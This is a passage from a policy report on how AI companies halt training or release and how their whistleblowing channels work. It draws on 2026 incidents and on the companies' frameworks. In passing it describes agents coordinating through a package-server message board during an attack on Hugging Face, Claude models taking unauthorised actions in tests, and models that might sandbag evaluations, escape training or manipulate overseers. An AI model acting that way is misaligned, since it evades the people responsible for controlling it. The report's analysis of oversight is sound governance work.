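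A neutral body could collect those too, but it would have a harder time than NASA hiding who sent them. Thousands of pilots fly the same kinds of aircraft on the same routes, but a report that hundreds of agents had built a message board on a package server could have come from only a few people at one company. The body might have to withhold the story and publish only the technical lesson, such as a warning to monitor package servers for messages between agents.

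## Who can halt training or release at an AI company

US developers need no licence to train or release a model, so the power to halt training or release lies mainly with the company building the model. The largest developers have each published a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities require a halt or particular safeguards. These frameworks are clearer about what should block a release than about what should stop training or internal deployment. Where they specify who decides, it is usually leaders and committees.

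### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains the company's own standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

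OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that the committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee can therefore overrule leadership on a release, but it is less clear whether it could stop a training run, since the power OpenAI announced was over launches.

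The Frontier Governance Framework rules out releasing a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the model may be "approved for continued development and internal use", but that sentence doesn't identify who approves it. The framework covers released models, and internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. It also addresses very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage, so an employee invoking the framework would have had to argue about what the same behaviour could lead to next.

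The framework mentions "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. An employee can start an investigation this way, but the investigators decide what to do. OpenAI comes closer to giving staff the power to halt work with its new 30-minute rule, under which it expects teams to pause an activity when a severe alert pages them. The rule would not help a researcher who reads a worrying transcript when no alert has gone off.

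### Anthropic's freedom to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to order pauses in development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even if the policy doesn't require them. This lets Anthropic halt for reasons not specified in advance, but an employee can't cite it as a requirement to pause when management would rather continue.

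An earlier version, Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, was more specific about models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately. The company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were in place. The policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer and anonymous reports of violations. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it.

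Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers help the trust learn of dangers, but they don't let it stop a training run. If management ignored a damning review, the trust's main recourse would presumably be to change the board, which is too slow for an emergency.

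### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as a pause. They also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

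One criterion was whether a company had a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it described such a role in detail. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. An employee at one of these companies who wanted to halt a training run might not be able to tell from the company's framework whom to persuade or who could reverse the decision.

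Overall scores ranged from 8% to Anthropic's 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does. The scores measure only what companies have published. A company could have a clear unpublished rule about who may halt a run, but outsiders couldn't check whether it followed the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have issued new documents since the review came out in December 2025.

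Vague wording also makes a company's commitments harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promised only to consider a pause would be hard to penalize under that rule for continuing.

None of the provisions described here lets an ordinary employee halt a training run or a release on their own judgement. OpenAI came closest, but its rule depends on an alert.

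### Who halted what in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also disclosed a two-week pause in training, which Kahn (2026) linked to the Hugging Face attack. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Pausing is roughly what the framework calls for at the critical level, although the attack gave OpenAI a separate reason to stop. Because the framework was OpenAI's own, the company could rewrite it just as one of its models may have triggered it.

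Anthropic paused some training that summer, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, a condition similar to Toyota's rule for restarting a line.

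Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called these temporary slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic's next halt was again a decision by its leadership. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full. The purpose was to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports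 that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called the six-week delay to the training run "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

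Amodei's figure describes how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters' figure estimates how much extra time the world gets. Neither includes the value of the safety work. If 100 people each spend six more weeks on alignment, they add more than eleven years of one person's work, which could matter more than the two or three days.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, so a shorter wait at this stage could achieve more than a longer one before pretraining. An employee who could halt only pretraining would therefore lack the more important power to stop the company from using a finished model to build the next one.

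Anthropic, the company behind the delay, opposes a general halt to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The decision therefore depends on what the leadership believes, and an employee who disagrees can only try to persuade them.

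The US government can sometimes overrule a company's decision to release a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Perez recounts. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the safeguards.

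The government used export controls for this order because no US law sets out who may halt an AI model for safety reasons. Later that month, OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. An employee has little way to predict whether the government will step in.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025 that any technical employee should be able to halt a training run. She was writing about a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, but most of the procedure could work in a company:

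1. An employee suspects that continuing to train a model would create an extreme and imminent risk. For example, the model may be trying to break out of its training environment, or it may have crossed a threshold set in advance. The employee may order an immediate halt, however junior they are.
2. A single designated contact carries out the order. Senior staff take turns in this role. Whoever holds it has no contact with the model during that time, in case the model has learned to manipulate people.
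3. Within an hour, the employee sends a report justifying the halt to the teams responsible for internal compliance and risk monitoring. A pause longer than an hour needs approval from someone more senior.
4. If the threat seems credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone lower down has resolved the concern, the board decides whether to extend the pause.
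5. Before training resumes, the technical team presents a safety case to the board. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

The employee has stop-the-line authority if the contact must carry out every order, but is only asking permission if the contact may refuse. The contact also has to be reachable at any hour, like the team leader who responds when a worker pulls the andon cord.

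The safety case is harder to fit into a company's routine. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If every halt required one, a single false alarm could stop a project for months, and managers would have a strong reason to discourage halts. The proposal makes more sense if a halt caused by a false alarm can end within the hour and only halts that reach the board require a safety case. A company that adopted the proposal would need to put that distinction in writing.

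The AI Futures Project argues more generally that disputes over whether a model is safe enough are unavoidable given the current state of the science, and would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a limit would be easier to check, but it would not help an engineer decide what to do about a particular run that looks wrong.

### The case for letting any employee halt a run

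The case for letting staff halt training or release rests on four claims: staff see danger first, waiting for permission is harmful, short pauses cause little disruption, and a company can limit abuse of the authority.

The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that staff see danger first, since an internal team noticed agents using a message board about six weeks before the attack. But staff can misjudge a danger they have noticed. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff worked out what the agents were doing and still advised against a halt, so giving them more authority to stop the work would have made no difference.

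Employees also can't halt a run over a danger that no test or transcript reveals, and a model may hide a danger by performing badly on purpose when it recognises a test. This is a good objection to relying on staff alone, but it doesn't justify denying them the authority to halt work over dangers they can see. Hastings-Woodhouse would add fixed checkpoints, for example before pretraining and before internal deployment, where work stops unless a large majority of the board votes to continue. A checkpoint doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but the board might still vote to continue if a model has fooled the tests.

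Authority to stop a system isn't much use without a working means of doing so, either. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually technical capacity in cases involving agents or physical harm, and legal or institutional authority in other cases. A company that gives its engineers the authority to halt agents also needs a way to find and stop every copy. Finding and stopping every copy took OpenAI several days in July.

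The harm from waiting depends on how quickly a danger develops. The Hugging Face attack moved so fast that a manager who replied the next morning could have been too late. More speculatively, an AI could improve itself from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this unproven but hard to rule out in advance, so prefers giving everyone immediate authority to call a halt.

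The alternative is to let employees request a pause and require a compliance team to review the request very quickly. The system that US agencies use to warn the president of urgent threats offers some precedent. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The State Department now runs exercises in which staff try to deliver such a message in less than ten minutes. If reviewers could answer a request to pause that quickly, it would matter less whether employees could halt work themselves, except for the fastest dangers. But a reviewer who has ten minutes and little information may well refuse the pause to avoid a delay.

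A short pause in training loses only some time and perhaps a little work, because engineers save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the last one. Halting a run is also not dangerous in itself, unlike halting a refinery. Suspending a model that is deployed internally is more disruptive, since hundreds of engineers may be using it for unrelated work. Withdrawing a released model is more disruptive still, as when Anthropic's customers lost access for more than two weeks in June. The argument for stop-the-line authority is therefore strongest for training runs and tests. An employee could reasonably have the power to delay a launch by a day, but someone more senior should probably decide whether to pull a product from millions of users.

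An employee who works for a rival or a foreign government, or who opposes the whole project, could use the authority for sabotage by stopping a run and claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk and relies on the one-hour limit to contain it, but a saboteur could get around the limit by ordering another halt as soon as the first one ended. A company could prevent this by letting each employee order only one halt over the same concern and requiring approval for any further halt. It could also suspend the authority of anyone who clearly lied about the reason, but not of someone who made an honest error.

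A saboteur would also have better options than ordering a halt. Someone with access to a training run could damage the data or introduce a subtle error, and might never be caught. Ordering a halt puts the person's name on a record and brings colleagues to look at what is wrong, although it might still appeal to someone who wanted to protest.

The last objection, that competitors won't pause, applies mainly to long pauses. Stelling and colleagues did find that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, which can lead each company to lower its standards in turn. But a one-hour halt uses up less than a twentieth of one percent of a three-month lead. A six-week pause would use up nearly half, and under the proposal an employee couldn't impose that alone. Competition is a much better reason for managers to review a pause than to forbid one.

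### What an hour's pause costs

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that each cost $3 an hour. If the company pauses the run and the chips sit idle, it loses $300,000 an hour. The pause is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of danger multiplied by the loss the pause would avoid. This is the same comparison as for the andon cord, but in dollars instead of minutes.

Suppose also that the danger, if it is real, would cause $1 billion in damage and that pausing would prevent all of it. For a one-hour pause, the employee needs to believe only that the chance of danger is greater than $300,000 divided by $1 billion, which is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Longer pauses need stronger evidence:

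| Length of pause | Cost of idle chips | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 day | $7.2 million | 0.72% |
| 1 week | $50.4 million | 5% |
| 6 weeks | $302.4 million | 30% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why longer pauses should require more approval. An engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster is right to stop for an hour or even a day. The first hour gives staff time to look for the additional evidence they would need to stop for a week.

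The formula is easy to misuse because it counts only the loss a pause would avoid, not the whole loss. If pausing would prevent the disaster only one time in ten, the avoided loss falls to $100 million, and the engineer needs a 0.3% chance of danger to justify an hour's pause. A pause may avoid no loss if nobody investigates during it. For example, OpenAI's two-day halt in early July did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

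The threshold for pausing also depends on whose losses count. If a company would pay for only a tenth of the damage and the public would bear the rest, the company would require ten times as much evidence before pausing if it considered only its own money. This is a reason not to leave the threshold entirely to managers whose job is to protect the company's finances. Pausing also has costs beyond idle chips, because engineers lose time restarting the run and a long delay may drive away customers. The company could recover some of the money by using the chips for something else in the meantime.

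### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far treats one employee at a time. Suppose instead that 200 people can each halt the run, and each has a 1% chance of doing so wrongly at some point during it. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody halts it wrongly is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one wrongful halt is about 87%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most inclined to act, and in a large group that person is quite likely to be mistaken. Even a well-meaning group can therefore act wrongly more often than any of its members would alone.

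A company could give fewer people the authority to call a halt. With 20 people instead of 200, the chance of a wrongful halt falls to about 18%. The chance is about the same if the company keeps all 200 but requires a colleague to agree, assuming the colleague would wrongly agree one time in ten. But both changes also make it more likely that a real danger goes unchallenged. The only person who has read the transcript may not be among the 20, and a colleague who looks calm may talk them out of calling a halt, as in the smoke-filled room experiment.

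The 87% figure depends on the errors being independent, which they often won't be. If everyone looks at the same misleading chart, many people may want to stop at once, and at other times nobody will. For the same individual error rate, this clustering makes a wrongful halt less likely in any given run. It also means ten worried engineers may be much weaker evidence than they appear.

A one-hour limit on halts leaves the chance of a wrongful halt at 87% but greatly reduces the damage. If a wrongful halt would otherwise last a week while people argued about it, the expected cost without a limit is 87% of $50.4 million, or about $44 million, counting only one such halt per run. With the limit, it is about $260,000.

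The value of the authority depends on the damage it prevents. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the run contains a hidden danger that would cause $1 billion in damage. If staff have to persuade a manager, the chance that somebody stops the run in time is 30%. If they can halt it themselves, the chance is 80%. The authority then avoids an extra $10 million in expected damage. That is far less than the $44 million cost of week-long mistakes, so a company with no time limit would be better off refusing its staff this power. With the one-hour limit, the damage avoided is almost forty times the cost of mistakes.

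The person who reviews a halt will also make mistakes. If they wrongly extend one mistaken halt in twenty to a full week, the expected cost rises to about $2.4 million, still well below the $10 million benefit. A reviewer who is too eager to restart is a bigger problem. If they cut short half of the justified halts, the chance of stopping a real danger in time falls from 80% to 40%, only ten percentage points higher than if staff had to ask a manager. The benefit then drops to $2 million, and the authority is no longer worth its cost.

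The time limit makes it practical to trust 200 people with the power to halt, but the result then depends heavily on whoever decides what happens after the first hour. A reviewer whose bonus depends on finishing the run on time would be a poor choice, though the offshore rules allow a similar conflict of interest. An AI company could avoid this by giving the decision to someone outside the team training the model who has enough technical knowledge to read the transcripts and no stake in the launch date.

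## Internal reporting channels at AI companies

Stop-the-line authority is little help with a problem that extends beyond one run, such as the weak monitoring that two OpenAI employees complained about before the Hugging Face attack. An internal reporting channel gives someone a duty to look into such concerns. Even people who go to the government often try their employer first. Three quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first reported internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns.

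### The parts of a channel

Suppose an evaluator believes that her company released a model without running a test that its safety framework requires. She may not be able to use the company's internal reporting channel if she is a contractor or has just resigned. The channel must also accept her type of concern. A hotline for breaches of law or company rules would accept a report of a skipped test, but it might not accept a concern that a correctly run test was too easy.

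If an employee's report goes to the legal department, the lawyers who receive it must act in the company's interest, which may not be hers. If she wants to stay anonymous, investigators need a way to send her questions, since they may otherwise be unable to act on a vague report. When the report concerns a release, the investigator shouldn't work for whoever approved it.

An employee who reports a concern needs feedback, at least to decide whether to take the matter elsewhere. An appeal lets someone new review the company's decision. A route to the board matters most when the complaint is about the chief executive, because everyone else in the company ultimately answers to that person.

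### Recording a concern and resolving it

A channel can have most of these parts without requiring anyone to decide whether the evaluator is right. Some channels only require the company to log the concern and pass it on, while others, such as the US nuclear regulator's process for Differing Professional Opinions, require a reasoned decision. A logged concern still has some value, because leaders can't later claim that nobody warned them.

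OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains two procedures, one of which covers misconduct such as fraud, harassment or deliberate violations of AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or a policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days.

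The other procedure is for AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model behaviour or too few safeguards. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews these with experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they are, or send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation" and promises to tell an anonymous reporter when it is over, but sets no deadline.

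OpenAI's reason is that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and judging such disputes takes a lot of context. A compliance officer probably shouldn't overrule researchers on what a test result means. But the nuclear regulator has the same problem, and it gives such disputes to a panel of independent experts.

The two employees' complaint would have qualified as a safety concern, since OpenAI lists weak monitoring as an example. Compliance would then have asked whether the right people had made an informed decision. The executives had already read the warning and decided to go ahead, so Compliance might well have closed the matter. The complaint could also have gone to the board's committee, but the employees would have had no right to insist on that.

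The evaluator who noticed the skipped test may have no way of knowing whether her colleagues skipped it on purpose or forgot. Skipping it on purpose is misconduct and calls for an investigation, while forgetting it is a safety concern and gets a review.

### What each company has published

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a controversy over contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and replaced it with the current 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published one in December 2025, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported. It covers only violations of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic keeps a broader whistleblowing policy internal. A channel tied to a framework gives staff little to report if the framework's commitments are vague.

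The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven of them had not published a dedicated whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Google DeepMind relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists several places to report concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta summarises an internal policy in its own code of conduct. xAI has said that its staff are protected if they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, but it has published no policy for internal reports. Mistral says it has a policy, and Alibaba includes some reporting rules in its code of ethics. The institute found nothing on whistleblowing from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

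Microsoft was not in that comparison. Stelling and colleagues note that the company's safety framework refers staff with concerns to existing channels, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation.

Companies that have described who can use their reporting channels allow fairly broad access. OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns and contractors, but former employees only where European law requires it. Google's code covers its employees and its extended workforce.

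A weaker point is who receives the reports. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved training and release decisions. An evaluator might therefore have been reporting a release to the person who approved it. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about that officer's conduct to board members. In mid-2026, Meta was developing a procedure under which every report of an AI risk would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. This could speed up the response, but that officer may also be responsible for the work in question.

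OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee. OpenAI's policy does not list the board as a place to report, although Compliance may refer a concern to the board.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the institute that their investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval, but employees have to take this on trust. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy does not make clear how independent the Compliance team is from executives, the legal department and human resources.

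The companies differ most in how they handle feedback and appeals. Among the nine developers, only OpenAI got credit from the institute for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. Only Google got any credit for letting the reporter appeal, based on its survey answers. An OpenAI employee who disagrees with the outcome of a review can take the concern to a regulator, but the policy provides no internal appeal.

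### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyses the requirement, and FindLaw publishes the text of the law.

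The company must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Under the law, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

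The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

These intervals suit a long dispute better than an emergency. If someone on the OpenAI team had reported the agents' message board as soon as the team noticed it in late May, the first update would have been due in late June. The directors might not have had to see the report until after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

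The law also requires only good faith to file a report through the channel, but its section on retaliation limits protection to employees with "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. Suppose a member of that team had honestly feared that the agents were escaping control and might cause a catastrophe, but had only the message board as evidence. They could have used the channel, but if the company had then identified and demoted them, a court might have decided that the message board did not give them reasonable cause to expect a billion dollars in damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause would have no claim under that section.

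The difference makes some sense, since a company benefits from hearing weak suspicions, while a court has to decide which ones justify a lawsuit. But an employee with an early, uncertain warning therefore depends heavily on staying anonymous, which is hard when only a few people could have seen the evidence.

OpenAI's own promise is wider. The company forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. It also opens its anonymous line to all staff, not only covered employees. However, AIWI warns that employees can't enforce a company policy in court unless it explicitly gives them that right, and that standard US employment contracts usually leave management free to act as it likes.

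AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to the monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or annual notice of staff rights that the law requires. OpenAI may provide all of these in practice, but an employee reading the policy wouldn't know to expect them.

### How outsiders have scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues included "speak-up culture" among their criteria for safety frameworks. They looked for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to letting staff speak up about violations. One researcher scored each framework from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

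The Future of Life Institute used a longer checklist of 29 items, mainly from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It scored each item from 0 to 10, using published documents and companies' answers to its survey, and gave zero where it had no information. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives the scores from the previous round.

| Company | Speak-up culture (Stelling and colleagues) | Policy quality, late 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Policy quality, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
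|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | 75% | not scored | not scored |

The two evaluations rate xAI and Google DeepMind very differently, largely because they used different sources. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks. xAI's includes a promise to protect whistleblowers, but Google DeepMind's does not address the subject. OpenAI got little credit because its detailed policy is a separate document. The institute also counted survey answers, so Google DeepMind could score higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy.

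Changes in the scores over time are also hard to interpret. Meta's score more than doubled, but no answers from Meta appear in the Future of Life Institute's earlier survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta may have improved its policy, or it may just have described it for the first time. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.7, although the company told the institute that nothing had changed since the year before.

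Small differences between the top scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it. The overall score is an average of five categories, and this item is one of eight in its category. Changing the item's score from 0 to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, while AIWI found no such process in the same policy.

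AIWI has concentrated on getting companies to publish their whistleblowing policies at all. It announced its campaign in *AI Companies* at an event on Capitol Hill in 2025, when OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published a policy. More than 35 signatories have joined. Anthropic published its policy some months later, but SB 53 had become law in the meantime, so the campaign may not have been the reason. AIWI also gave OpenAI 13 recommendations on its old policy and found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

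Publication lets outsiders find gaps like the missing appeal, but it doesn't show whether staff know about the channel. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know their company's policy. A score for a document also can't show whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had committed to. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's whistleblowing scores "reasonable" but thought Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) against a former director.

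### Measuring whether a channel works

All nine developers scored zero in the 2026 index for tracking the effectiveness of their channels. The Future of Life Institute notes that large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, already publish annual statistics. AI developers could start with four figures, though each can mislead.

The number of reports per employee shows whether anyone uses the channel, but it is as ambiguous as the number of pulls on an andon cord. It also varies by chance. A company that averages 20 safety reports a year would get between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years, even if nothing had changed. Safety reports need a separate count, because complaints about pay or harassment could easily outnumber them.

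The share of reports that a company upholds is an unreliable measure of their quality because the company is judging itself. Suppose one company upholds 20 of 100 reports and another upholds 8 of 10. The second has the higher percentage, but the first has found more problems, and its staff are evidently willing to report weak suspicions. An outsider could check a sample of the rejected reports. If 5 of 20 sampled at the first company turned out to be right, it had probably missed about 20 problems among the 80 it rejected. OpenAI would have to change its procedure to calculate the share of safety concerns it upholds, because its reviews don't have to decide whether the reporter was right.

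A company's median response time can hide long delays on serious reports. If it closes nine minor reports in two days each and takes 200 days over a serious one, its median is two days. It can also improve the figure by rejecting difficult reports quickly or leaving out unfinished cases. For AI safety, it would be more useful to know how many people who reported concerns about a launch or training run got an answer before it went ahead.

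The later careers of people who reported are the best evidence of retaliation, but also the hardest to interpret. A company could compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and reviews before the report. Later reviews are a poor basis for comparison because a bad one may itself be retaliation. People who report may also have been unhappy already, and so more likely to leave. The numbers will usually be small. Suppose 4 of 12 reporters leave within two years, compared with 15% of their colleagues. If reporters were no more likely to leave than colleagues, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing at least that many departures. Anonymous reporters don't appear in the figures, and publishing details about twelve people might identify some of them, so an outside auditor may have to do the comparison privately.

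None of these four figures covers people who stay silent. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The US nuclear regulator fell just short of 70% on a similar question in 2015. The most frightened employees may not believe that a survey is anonymous, so the true share could be lower than the survey result.

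After each serious incident, a company can also count how many people had known of the danger and how many of them had used the channel. Before the fatal antiseptic error at Virginia Mason, many people had known of the danger and apparently none had used the channel. For OpenAI, the count would include the team that saw the message board in May and the two employees who wrote to executives. The count of people who knew can be too high, because after an accident people tend to remember a passing doubt as a clear warning.

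## Confidentiality and the case for disclosing outside the company

An employee may think an internal review reached the wrong answer, and OpenAI's policy offers no appeal inside the company. The employee may then want to tell someone outside, but they have usually signed several contracts that make this risky. Some of those contracts protect information that should stay secret.

### What keeps AI staff quiet

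Most technology workers sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company. It forbids them from sharing information the company has not published, and it usually still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement goes further because it covers opinions. An engineer who calls a former employer reckless may break this agreement without revealing any secret.

AI staff often receive much of their pay as shares in the company that "vest", or become theirs, over time. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. At Anthropic, nothing vests in the first six months, according to an interview in Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Employees normally keep vested shares for good, but shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. A company that decides who may take part in a share sale can therefore still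 put pressure on people who left long ago.

Arbitration clauses require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employee may still win, but colleagues with the same complaint may never hear about it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes these clauses as a way for companies to keep disputes out of view. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave.

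Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed in 2018 that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Several federal inquiries followed. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts Wylie among the first technology whistleblowers to risk being sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

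### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Like other departing employees, he was expected to sign an exit agreement containing a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. Some departing employees had only seven days to decide. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

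The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, the same week that two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI resigned. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published company documents, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. The signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

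OpenAI then wrote to former employees to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

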